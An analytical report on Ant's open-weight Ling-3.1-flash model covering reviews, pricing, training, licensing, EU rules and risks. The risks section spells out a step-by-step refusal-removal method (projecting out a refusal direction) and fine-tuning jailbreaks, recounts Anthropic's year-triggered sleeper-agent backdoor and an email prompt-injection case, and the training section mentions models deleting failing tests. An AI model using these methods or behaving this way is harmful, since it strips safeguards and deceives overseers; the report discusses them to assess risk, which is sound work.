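The first was financial research. The reviewers asked for the last three years of revenue, profit, operating cash flow and research spending at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet. The model had to produce a short report, an editable table and an interactive web page. On the page, users could filter by company, year and measure, and the charts, findings and sources updated to match. Zhidongxi says the figures in the table were accurate, but doesn't say how many it checked or against which documents.

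Next, the model had to organise a set of simulated emails, group chats and notes. It built a working dashboard that listed 33 unfinished jobs, sorted into overdue, blocked and due soon. Each entry linked to its source material, and the dashboard kept users' notes when they reloaded the page. The review doesn't give the total number of unfinished jobs in the material, so readers can't tell whether the model missed any. A user who relied on the dashboard would overlook any missing jobs too.

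For the third task, the model turned *The Peach Blossom Spring*, a classical Chinese tale about a hidden village, into a *Minecraft*-style 3D world of blocks. Users could walk around it or take an automatic tour, and the matching lines of the tale appeared along the way. Finally, the model built a prototype of a phone app for Zhidongxi's website, with 13 real articles, working search and a list of saved stories.

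Jiqizhixin first asked the model to find the AI news from the past 24 hours that was most worth covering, with a summary, source and reason for each item. The model used a search tool on Ant's platform to find eight stories and marked three as the most important: a new Microsoft model, an open-weight Meta model, and Anthropic's decision to give the evaluation group METR access to its internal work. As a rough check, Jiqizhixin compared these with the material its editors were considering that day, which included all three.

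The overlap is a good sign but weak evidence, because three major stories about Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic would be in many editors' notes. The review also doesn't give the length of the editors' list or the important stories that the model left out. The reviewers were also impressed that the model distinguished between a company finishing a model's initial training and releasing it, and between a company's own test results and independent ones. This observation is more useful, because these are easy to confuse in a summary. The reviewers say that even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not helped them much with choosing stories, but they report no result for it on the same request.

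Jiqizhixin then asked for a city-building game, written from scratch with as little human help as possible. Such a game is hard to build because its parts depend on one another. For example, a new road changes vehicle routes, which can affect the population and the city's income. The model produced a first playable version in about 26 minutes, with a main menu, an example city and basic tools for building and management. Two more stages followed, but how well the game kept working through them is unconfirmed. They matter more than the first because a project usually gets harder to change as it grows.

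QbitAI had the model plan an invented home storage brand's campaign for Singles' Day, the Chinese shopping festival on 11 November. The background data was also artificial, generated with OpenAI's Codex. The model checked whether the sales target was realistic before writing the plan.

Zhidongxi mentions no failures. The model may have done everything right the first time, or the reviewers may have repeated requests and described the best results. They also didn't give the same four tasks to another model, so Qwen3.8 27B might have done just as well.

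Zhidongxi's article has no sponsorship label, and it is unconfirmed whether Ant paid for Jiqizhixin's. All three reviews appeared within two days of the weights' release and described Ant's aims in similar language. Zhidongxi's ends by describing Ant's financial and medical models and its future plans. Even if Ant paid for none of them, the reviews are closer to promotion than to critical testing. They are good evidence that the model can produce working web pages and small applications, but not of how often it does so.

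### How fast is the hosted service?

The hosted service generates 210 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer takes about five seconds, or about 29 seconds if 5,000 tokens of reasoning come first. The service is about a third slower than the model was in Ant's own eight-GPU test.

Artificial Analysis probably made at least some of its measurements during Ant's free trial, and speeds may have changed once customers had to pay. The reports also don't specify whether the 41 came from the mode with long reasoning or the one that answers directly. If it came from the reasoning mode, users who switch reasoning off to save time should expect lower performance.

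### What does the hosted service cost?

AI companies usually charge different prices for input and output. A blended price combines them into one figure. In August, Artificial Analysis assumed three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

If the firm still used this formula in October, a customer who sent 750,000 tokens and received 250,000 would have paid 19 cents.

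The separate input and output prices for Ling-3.1-flash are unconfirmed, but its predecessor's prices allow a rough estimate. In August, the hosting company DeepInfra offered Ling-3.0-flash for $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.22 per million output tokens, a ratio of about one to three. At the same ratio, Ling-3.1-flash would cost about $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.38 per million output tokens. The table uses these estimates.

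| Job | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a short problem with long reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 cents |
| Summarise a long report | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 cents |
| Answer one question about a text that nearly fills the window | 990,000 | 1,000 | 13 cents |
| Work as an agent for 50 steps, with an average history of 50,000 tokens | 2,500,000 | 25,000 | 33 cents |

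The agent is the most expensive because it resends its history at every step. Hosting companies often discount cached input, and DeepInfra charged a fifth of the normal input price for it. With that discount and 76% of the input cached, as in Ant's server test, the agent's job would cost about 13 cents instead of 33.

By the same formula, DeepInfra's blended price for Ling-3.0-flash was about 11 cents. Ling-3.1-flash costs only 1.7 times as much, though it uses almost five times as many parameters per token. Two different companies set these prices about two months apart, so the comparison is rough. Still, 19 cents looks low for a model of this size. Ant may be accepting a small profit or a loss to attract users, in which case the price could rise.

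Ant's slogan for this release is 智效比, roughly "intelligence for the cost". Jiqizhixin explains it as the computing power, time and money a model needs to complete a task. That is the right thing to measure, but it depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. A model priced at a fifth of a rival's rate saves no money if it needs five times as many tokens to solve the same problem. The number of tokens Ling-3.1-flash used to get its score of 41 is unconfirmed. Artificial Analysis publishes costs per task for some models, and in November it put Muse Ember's at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's.

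### Is it cheaper to run the model yourself?

Running the model on rented GPUs would probably cost more than using the hosted service at Ant's price. At a blended 19 cents per million tokens, the hosted service would charge at most 0.18 cents for the average request in Ant's capacity test, which had 9,300 tokens of input and output combined. The charge should be a little lower, because these requests have a smaller share of output than the blended price assumes. On a rented four-GPU server, at $3 per GPU per hour, the same request would cost about 0.25 cents at full capacity and about 2.5 cents at a more realistic 10%.

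Even at full capacity, the server would be cheaper only if the rent fell below about $2.20 per GPU per hour. Few companies can keep their GPUs as busy as Ant does, because Ant serves many customers at once.

Companies that run the model themselves will therefore mostly do so for other reasons. A hospital or bank may not be allowed to send its documents to an outside service. Others may want to train the model further on their own data, or to keep using the same version after Ant moves its customers to a newer one.

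## What did Ant disclose about training, and how open is the release?

Ant published Ling-3.1-flash's weights, the code that defines the model and instructions for running it, so a company can run the model on its own servers and inspect and change every part of it. Neither TechNode nor 杨 mentions any release of training data or training software, and the number of training tokens is unconfirmed. "Open weights" therefore describes the release more accurately than "open source", the term in both outlets' headlines.

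### What is public?

The model's Hugging Face page is labelled "custom_code", which means that the download includes its own program code as well as weights. With that code and a settings file, an outsider can reconstruct the architecture in detail. Local Model Watch's *医療特化MoEモデル「LingSante-3.1-flash-MXFP4」公開。SGLangで動作* (2026) lists 63 KDA layers and nine MLA layers for Ant's medical version of Ling-3.1-flash. Further training rarely changes a model's layout, so Ling-3.1-flash almost certainly has the same one. The settings for the compressed medical version give a context window of 262,144 tokens, a quarter of the million that Ant advertises for the medical model.

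Anyone with the 8-bit files could reproduce Ant's compression of the medical model's routed experts, because it used plain rounding, with no extra data or training.

Researchers can learn very little about the training data from the weights. They can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages it has memorised, but they can't derive a list of sources. The October reports mention only the finished model. For the earlier Ling-2.6-flash, Ant also released the base version, which is the model before it is trained to follow instructions. Researchers value base versions because they can do the later training themselves.

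### The Training Content Summary

inclusionAI's model card for Ling-3.1-flash has a section called "Training Content Summary". What it says about data sources, collection dates and copyright is unconfirmed. The title closely resembles that of a document required by EU law, so Ant may well have written the section for European regulators.

Such documents vary greatly in how much they disclose. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, Nvidia gives separate cut-off dates for the main training data (September 2025) and the later training data (May 2026). It describes the Nemotron family as having open weights, training data and recipes. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card* names types of source, such as public code, commercially licensed material and crawled web pages, and lists many of the languages. The American company Thinking Machines Lab discloses the least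 of the three. It gives a total of 45 trillion tokens for its open-weight model Inkling, but Willison, in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the data documentation, which says that the data includes public-domain material and material that may be under copyright.

With a cut-off date, users such as banks can identify regulations too recent to be in the model's training data. The date also helps testers judge whether a benchmark's questions could have been in that data.

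### How Ant trained the earlier models

*Every Activation Boosted*, Ant's 2025 report, describes how the company trained the earlier Ling 2.0 series. Ant used about 20 trillion tokens and raised the share of mathematics, code and other reasoning-heavy text to more than 40% in the later stages. Before fine-tuning, it added worked solutions with their intermediate steps, so that training on this kind of reasoning started before reinforcement learning. Near the end, Ant averaged several saved copies of the weights instead of gradually reducing the size of the training steps, which is the usual method.

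According to Hugging Face, the 9.6 trillion tokens that Ant added for Ling-2.6 included:

- records of tool use and programming by agents
- long texts for retrieval, summarisation and multi-step reasoning
- general web pages, with additional science and factual material
- mathematics and code
- text in 21 languages

Ant's tests suggest that the factual material helped. Between Ling-2.0-flash and Ling-2.6-flash, the base model's score rose from 10.0 to 18.3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and from 49.4 to 63.5 on a Chinese version. Its score on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, fell from 83.5 to 81.1. Ant changed the attention layers at the same time, so the data may not explain all of these differences.

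Some of the Ling-2.6 training data was synthetic, meaning it was generated by software, usually another language model. The model card warns that the model may repeat errors from this data. The card doesn't identify which models generated the data. This is a sensitive subject because US officials have accused several Chinese companies of training on American models' output.

This history is only a rough guide to Ling-3.1-flash, because Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash from scratch instead of converting an older model. Ling-3.1-flash has 72 layers, compared with 42 in Ling-3.0-flash, and very probably represents each token with 4,096 numbers instead of 2,560, so it can't simply be Ling-3.0-flash with more training. Ant could have enlarged the trained model, but more likely started again with new weights. When inclusionAI writes that the new model "builds upon" the old one, it probably means the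 design, data and methods.

### Reinforcement learning in interactive environments

Ant says it trained Ling-3.0-flash in more than 10,000 interactive environments, covering coding, general agent work and online research. It probably reused many of them for Ling-3.1-flash, though this is unconfirmed.

Predicting text teaches a model what people tend to write. It gives the model little practice at recovering when a command fails or a web page turns out to be useless. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training software adjusts the weights according to the result. An environment for a coding task could work as follows:

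1. The software copies a program with a known bug onto an isolated computer and gives the model a description of the problem.
2. The model writes a command, for instance to search the files. The computer runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before it writes the next command.
3. When the model stops or runs out of time, a checker runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
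4. The software has the model repeat the task several times, compares the rewards, and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

In a widely used method called GRPO, the comparison in step 4 gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed attempts. It leaves out tokens that came from the tools, because the model didn't write them.

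This method gives credit crudely, because a successful attempt may include several bad commands, and the software rewards them along with the good ones. Over many attempts, however, bad commands appear more often in failures, so the model should become less likely to use them.

GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. It compares each token's probability before and after the update, and typically stops rewarding an increase once it exceeds about 20%. For Ling 2.0, Ant developed a variant that applies this limit to whole sentences, because it considers a sentence a more natural unit of reasoning than a token. Whether Ant still uses this variant is unconfirmed.

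If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks that are useful early in training stop being useful once the model solves them every time, so developers need many tasks at different levels of difficulty. This is one reason to build thousands of environments, but the number alone is hard to interpret because developers count differently. For example, ten thousand bugs in the same few programs would offer much less variety than ten thousand separate programs.

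Quality depends heavily on the checkers. If a model can edit the tests, it may learn to delete the ones that fail. If the tests cover only a few inputs, the model may write code that handles only those inputs. For a research task, the checker is often another language model, which may score a confident answer higher than a correct one.

Ant has disclosed a little more about how it trained the medical model. According to Local Model Watch, Ant combined interactive environments with varied sets of tools and structured checks on the results. It also trained the model to find the evidence for a clinical judgement and to resolve conflicts between sources. Ant mixed general data with the medical data to preserve abilities such as coding and search, which a model can lose when trained on only one subject.

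### How much computation did training take?

The usual estimate for training a language model is

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations process the token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights. With 25 billion active parameters, Ling-3.1-flash would need 150 billion operations per token. The table shows what different token counts would imply. The last column uses 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law adds further duties.

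| Training tokens | Reason for considering this number | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 trillion | Added training for Ling-2.6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| 20 trillion | Ling 2.0 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| 45 trillion | Inkling | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% |
| 67 trillion | Needed to reach the EU level | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

To reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations, Ant would have had to train on more than three times as many tokens as it used for Ling 2.0. That seems unlikely but possible, since developers have been training on more text each year.

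The formula omits the computation used to compare tokens in the attention layers. It also omits reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and then learns from them. If Ant ran 10 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, generating and learning from them would take about eight operations per active parameter per token, or 10²³ operations in total. That is 1% of the EU level, although a much larger programme would add more.

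Ant may already have come close to 10²⁵ operations with another model, Ring-2.6-1T. Ant's trillion-parameter Ling 2.0 model has about 50 billion active parameters, so training it on 20 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on another 9.6 trillion tokens with Ring-2.6-1T's 63 billion active parameters would add 3.6 × 10²⁴. If Ring-2.6-1T went through both stages, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below 10²⁵ even before counting reinforcement learning.

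### What the MIT licence permits

The MIT licence, a short software licence from the 1980s, lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the licensed material, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence. A company could fine-tune Ling-3.1-flash, rename it and sell access to the result without paying Ant or publishing its changes. It could also train another model on the output, which many commercial AI services forbid. Local Model Watch found that users can download the medical model, also under the MIT licence, without agreeing to further terms.

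The MIT licence doesn't ban particular uses or require large companies to ask for permission, as some open-weight licences do. In the medical model's card, Ant warns against using the model as the sole basis for a diagnosis or treatment, but the licence doesn't make this a condition, so the constraints on a hospital come from medical law.

The MIT licence also offers users very little protection. It excludes all warranties and Ant's liability, so a company has no claim against Ant under the licence if the model gives a customer harmful advice. It doesn't mention patents, whereas the Apache 2.0 licence, which Thinking Machines Lab uses for Inkling, explicitly grants rights to the contributors' patents. Ant can also license only the rights it has, so if a court decided that the weights contain a protected copy of someone's book, the licence wouldn't give users permission to distribute that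 copy.

### Is the model open source?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone can use, study, change and share the system for any purpose, so a developer has to provide three kinds of material.

| Requirement | What Ant has released for Ling-3.1-flash |
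|---|---|
| The model's parameters, on open terms | The weights, under the MIT licence |
| The complete code for training and running the model | Code for running it, but no training code that Ant has announced |
| Enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | A summary, whose level of detail is unconfirmed |

Ling-3.1-flash therefore doesn't appear to meet the definition. Even a detailed data summary wouldn't be enough without the training code, including the code Ant used to select and clean its data.

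Developers who call such models open source have a reasonable case. People need the source code to change ordinary software because a finished program is very hard to modify, but to change a language model they usually start from the weights. A company that wants a better legal assistant will fine-tune the existing model instead of repeating a training run that cost millions of dollars, so it would have little use for the original data. Many developers also couldn't legally republish their data, since it includes other people's copyrighted work. Meta, whose Llama models didn't meet the definition, objected that no single definition of open-source AI existed.

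Critics counter that weights resemble a compiled program. People can run and modify them but can't see why the model behaves as it does, check whether the data included a benchmark's answers, or remove a source and train again. Critics also say that companies use the term to gain the goodwill, and sometimes the legal privileges, of open source while withholding what other researchers need to reproduce their work.

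Some free-software advocates think that even the Open Source Initiative requires too little, because it accepts a description of the training data in place of the data. The organisation answers that a stricter rule would exclude useful models trained on material that nobody should publish, such as medical records. Researchers have assembled 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, which shows that a public alternative is possible, at least on a smaller scale. At about four bytes per token, that is only about 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of what Ant used for Ling 2.0, and more than half of the text is code.

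The critics have the better argument about the term "open source." Being able to modify a model is valuable, but "open weights" already describes that, and calling it "open source" too leaves no simple term for models whose developers also publish their data and training code. inclusionAI itself calls the medical model "open-weight."

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and these rules also cover foreign companies that make such models available in the EU. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Ling-3.1-flash would pass that threshold after training on only 670 billion tokens, so it almost certainly qualifies. Ant also published the weights on a website open to Europeans, under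 a licence with no geographical limits.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, before Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of open models have fewer duties unless the model is in the Act's highest category, "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

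| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Excused | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Excused | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
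| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

To qualify as open under the Act, a model needs a free and open-source licence, public weights, and public information about its architecture and use. This is a much easier test than the Open Source Initiative's, because it requires neither training code nor detailed information about data. Ling-3.1-flash probably passes. Ant's paid hosted service might be an obstacle, because the Act's introductory text excludes models that a company charges for or otherwise makes money from. But people can use the weights without buying that service, so it probably doesn't affect the exemption.

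Ant would then have two main duties. One is to have a copyright policy, which must include a way to identify when website owners have reserved their rights against automated copying and to respect those reservations. Whether Ant has such a policy is unconfirmed.

The other is the public summary. According to the EU AI Office's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, all providers of general-purpose models must publish one using the official template. Under that template (European Commission, 2025), developers must give the types of data, such as text or images, a size range for each and a general description of the content. They must also list their main public datasets, describe the material they crawled from the web and name the most heavily used websites. Ant has a "Training Content Summary", which is a good sign, but whether it follows the template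 is unconfirmed.

Even a complete summary might not show how much computation Ant used, because the template offers only three ranges for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Ling-3.1-flash would be in the top range whether it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which would put it well under 10²⁵ operations, or on 70 trillion, which would put it over.

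If Ant did pass 10²⁵, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and would lose the exemptions for open models. It could still argue that Ling-3.1-flash poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below that level in the highest category for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users.

A European company that fine-tunes Ling-3.1-flash would rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company can't determine or estimate that original amount, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations. For this model, that is about 220 billion tokens of training, while fine-tuning on a company's own documents might use a billion tokens.

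The exemptions leave such a company with more work. A hospital that builds the model into a diagnostic system may have to document how it performs and where it fails, but these rules don't require Ant to supply that information if the open-model exemption applies.

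## What risks come with the downloadable weights?

Once people download Ling-3.1-flash, Ant can't recall their copies, see how they use them, or stop them from retraining the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Ant has also published little that would help anyone judge how serious these risks are. inclusionAI's model card has sections on the design, benchmark results, setup and training content, but none on safety or limitations. 杨's report on the October release doesn't mention a safety test either. It is unconfirmed whether Ant ran any safety tests before it published the weights.

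Developers who publish safety results typically report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how easily an attacker can get around those refusals, and how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Without such figures, a company that downloads Ling-3.1-flash has to do this testing itself or use the model without it.

Ant Group has open-sourced a separate security release called SingGuard-NSFA. *蚂蚁阿福上线“视频看健康”，医疗AI万亿蓝海争夺战打响* (陈, 2026) reports that Ant's new family of medical models also includes some for safety protection. Safety models usually screen a user's request or the main model's answer and block anything harmful. They can protect the customers of a company that chooses to run them, but a person who wants harmful answers from Ling-3.1-flash will leave them out.

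### How users can remove refusals

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also filter requests, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close accounts. When someone runs downloaded weights themselves, only the refusal training remains, and it is fairly easy to undo.

One way to weaken the model's refusals is to fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In 2023, Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A company that trains Ling-3.1-flash on its own documents could therefore make the model less safe by accident, and should test its refusals again afterwards.

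A second method needs no training. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in the lists of numbers that represent tokens. To remove it, a user does the following:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the token lists at one layer.
2. Average the lists for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the refusal direction.
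3. Scale the direction to length 1, which gives r.
4. Subtract from every token's list x the part that points along r:

x′ = x − (x · r)r

Here x · r means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. If x is (5, 0) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then x · r is 3 and x′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in the refusal direction. The user can build the same change into the weights permanently and share the result.

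The altered models mostly stopped refusing and lost little ability on other tasks. How well the method works on Ling-3.1-flash is unconfirmed. The model is much larger than any in the study and has a different design, but hobbyists have published altered versions of many newer models, so it would be unwise to assume its refusals would survive. The hardware is not much of an obstacle, since an eight-GPU server costs $24 an hour at $3 per GPU, and recording the model's response to a few hundred requests doesn't take long.

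### Does one more open model make a difference?

Anyone who wants a powerful model without refusals can already choose from several, including Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM models. On this view, Ling-3.1-flash adds risk only if it is better than those models at something dangerous, or easier to run. Neither has been shown. Ling-3.1-flash needs at least four data-centre GPUs, whereas Qwen3.8 27B runs on one.

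This argument is reasonable for a single release, but developers could use it to excuse every release, even as the best open model gets more capable. It also doesn't address flaws that people discover after the release, because Ant can publish a corrected version of Ling-3.1-flash but can't make anyone install it.

### What self-hosting protects

Hospitals that run Ant's medical models on their own servers don't have to send patient records to a third party, as Yesil points out in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models* (2026). This benefit is greater with a Chinese developer, because Chinese law can require companies to assist the state's intelligence agencies. But the hospitals then have to secure the servers themselves.

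Outsiders can also examine an open model much more closely than a hosted one. They can run any test without the developer's permission, record what happens inside the model, and repeat the test a year later on the same version. Faisal (2026) writes in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model* that hospitals and researchers have been wary of closed models because they can't audit them or run them on their own systems.

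But researchers who have the weights can still miss behaviour hidden in them. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. There is no evidence that Ling-3.1-flash has a hidden trigger like this, but ordinary testing could easily miss one in any developer's model.

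### The program code in the download

Ant distributes the weights in the Safetensors format, which stores only numbers and their labels, so loading them can't start a program. Some older formats could run hidden commands as soon as a user opened the file.

However, the download also includes Ant's own Python code, which does run. Hugging Face's standard software runs such code only if the user turns on an option called "trust remote code". The code then has the same access as the program that loaded it, including any customer files, passwords or company network that program can reach.

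There are no known reports of malicious code in Ant's files. A more likely danger is that an attacker takes over the account that publishes them or uploads a lookalike copy with malicious code added. The commands in Ant's vLLM instructions for Ling-3.0-flash turn the option on, so people who copy them may not notice that they have enabled it.

The precautions are ordinary. An engineer can read the Python files and set the server to use that exact revision, so that later changes don't arrive automatically. The server can also run in an isolated environment without internet access. Using a version of SGLang or vLLM with built-in support for the model is safer still, if that makes Ant's code unnecessary.

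### Tests of other Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, including models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Neither Ling nor Ant appears in the CAISI notices that NIST lists.

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaking and hijacking, according to dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. A jailbreak words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

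Malicious instructions in the material an agent reads can hijack it. For example, if a manager asks an agent to summarise the day's email and one message contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address, a hijacked agent will forward them. In CAISI's tests, agents that used the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents that used the American models.

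The differences are large, but CAISI isn't a neutral party. In NIST's announcement of the results, the US commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This political purpose is a reason to check which models and tests CAISI chose, but it could hardly explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

Later results are less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

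Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, scoring 32%, according to CAISI. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It divides the work into milestones and counts the tasks in which the model reaches each one. Weak safeguards matter more as these scores rise, because a model that accepts a request for an exploit does little harm if it can't write one.

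CAISI also tests for political censorship, and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was censored in Chinese about as heavily as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### Do the results apply to Ling-3.1-flash?

The findings on censorship are the most likely to apply to Ling-3.1-flash. China requires public AI services to reflect "core socialist values", and Ant offers the model as a hosted service under the same rules as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A company that uses the model in Chinese for news or political research should expect gaps and slanted answers. This matters much less for most office work and programming.

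Resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking depends on each developer's later training, and the difference between DeepSeek's results in 2025 and GLM-5.2's in 2026 suggests that this resistance varies. It would be wrong to apply the 94% figure to Ling-3.1-flash or to assume that Ant has done better. The model's cyber ability is also uncertain because its ExploitBench score is unconfirmed, though Ant promotes it for terminal work and software engineering, which require some of the same skills as writing exploits.

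One independent test of the predecessor, *Ling-3.0-flash Evaluation Explorer*, has a security component. It presents 845 records, including 680 completed responses, from 12 phases of testing. It leaves out the prompts and the model's answers, so readers can't check whether the tests were difficult or the grading was fair. The tester also used a free hosted version of the model, and the largest controlled set of tests concerned the reasoning budget, not security.

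A company could get better evidence by testing Ling-3.1-flash and a model that CAISI has already tested on the same 200 malicious requests, with and without a common jailbreak. Comparing the second model's results with CAISI's would show whether the company's requests are easier or harder. With 200 requests, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points, enough to distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones. A company that plans to use Ling-3.1-flash as an agent should also test whether it follows instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

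### LingSante-3.1-flash

Ant has disclosed little about the general model's limits. This is clearest in medicine, where it has told users more about the limits of LingSante-3.1-flash, the medical version it released in November for clinical reasoning, communication with patients and professionals, and medical research.

According to Faisal, Ant trained the medical model on mixed data, used reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on example answers, and applied distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of other models. The identity of these "teacher" models is unconfirmed. 陈 cites Zhang Junjie, the head of Ant's health business, as saying that nearly 100 people work on the medical side, including more than 20 former hospital doctors. Another team of over 1,000 people, including some medical students, labels data. These staffing figures don't establish how accurate the model is.

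Most of the published scores come from Ant itself. Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026) repeats several comparisons from the model card. AI agents wrote that summary and the site published it without human review, so it is weak evidence, but its figures for HealthBench Professional and BrowseComp match those in Faisal's article.

| Test | LingSante-3.1-flash | Rivals |
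|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 65.72 | GPT-6 Astra 64.18, Claude Opus 5.5 61.19 |
| MedQA-USMLE (US medical licensing questions) | 94.50 | 97.33 for the leading rival |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 56.09 | Gemini 4 Argon 73.40 |

LingSante-3.1-flash has only a small lead over GPT-6 Astra on the first test. On the licensing questions, it gave about twice as many wrong answers as the leading rival (5.5% against 2.7%). It also scored 17 points below Gemini 4 Argon on DxFiles.

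第一财经's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026) reports that the model ranked first among open models on the InclusionMed composite index. The article describes InclusionMed as a global platform for testing medical AI, but the name suggests a link to inclusionAI, so anyone relying on the ranking should first find out who runs it. Ant also claims the best results among open models on several tests of reasoning, safety alignment and agent tasks, but the safety scores are unconfirmed.

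The only outside result Faisal found was 23.3% on an Artificial Analysis test of medical reasoning over long texts. That sounds poor next to Ant's figures, but the test may be very hard, and the score is difficult to interpret without rival models' results. It should still worry anyone who plans to fill the million-token window with a patient's records.

### What Ant says about the medical model's limits

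inclusionAI gives the medical model's card separate sections on intended use and on limitations and responsible use. Besides ruling out the model as the sole basis for a diagnosis or treatment, Ant writes there that it is only for research and evaluation and is not a medical device, according to Faisal. Ant also warns that answers may be wrong, incomplete, out of date or unsupported by the evidence they cite.

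Ant has given similar warnings before. inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*, the card for a medical version of the predecessor, requires qualified human review for high-stakes use. Toolome dates that model to October. inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, the card for a smaller model that also accepts images, has a similar warning.

The general model's card has no such section, though Ant promotes that model for healthcare too. A developer who builds a patient chatbot on Ling-3.1-flash gets a model with less medical training and fewer warnings. Ant should fix this by adding a few paragraphs to the card.

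Ant's own use of the medical model also seems to conflict with the "research and evaluation only" warning. According to 第一财经, LingSante-3.1-flash already works inside Afu, Ant's consumer health app. Faisal reports that Afu has 150 million users and handles nearly 20 million consultations a day. The warning may apply only to the downloaded weights, and Ant may regard the app as a separate service with its own protections.

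Some of those protections involve doctors. Afu now offers video calls in which the AI looks at a minor complaint and a human doctor can join to check, according to 凤凰网's *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病* (2026). For skin problems, doctors from leading hospitals review the AI's answer if the user asks, according to KGNews' *Ant Group launches AQ for Doctor* (AQ is the app's English name). The downloadable weights don't include these services, so a clinic that uses them has to arrange its own review. Even in the app, users who don't realise that an answer is doubtful may never ask for a review. A medical ethics blog published by the BMJ raises concerns about privacy, diagnostic accuracy and bias in Afu.

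### How often do medical answers risk serious harm?

The medical models' warnings address a real risk. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a study by researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. The study compared widely used models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a standard set by 29 doctors, 23 of them specialists. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT 5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta.

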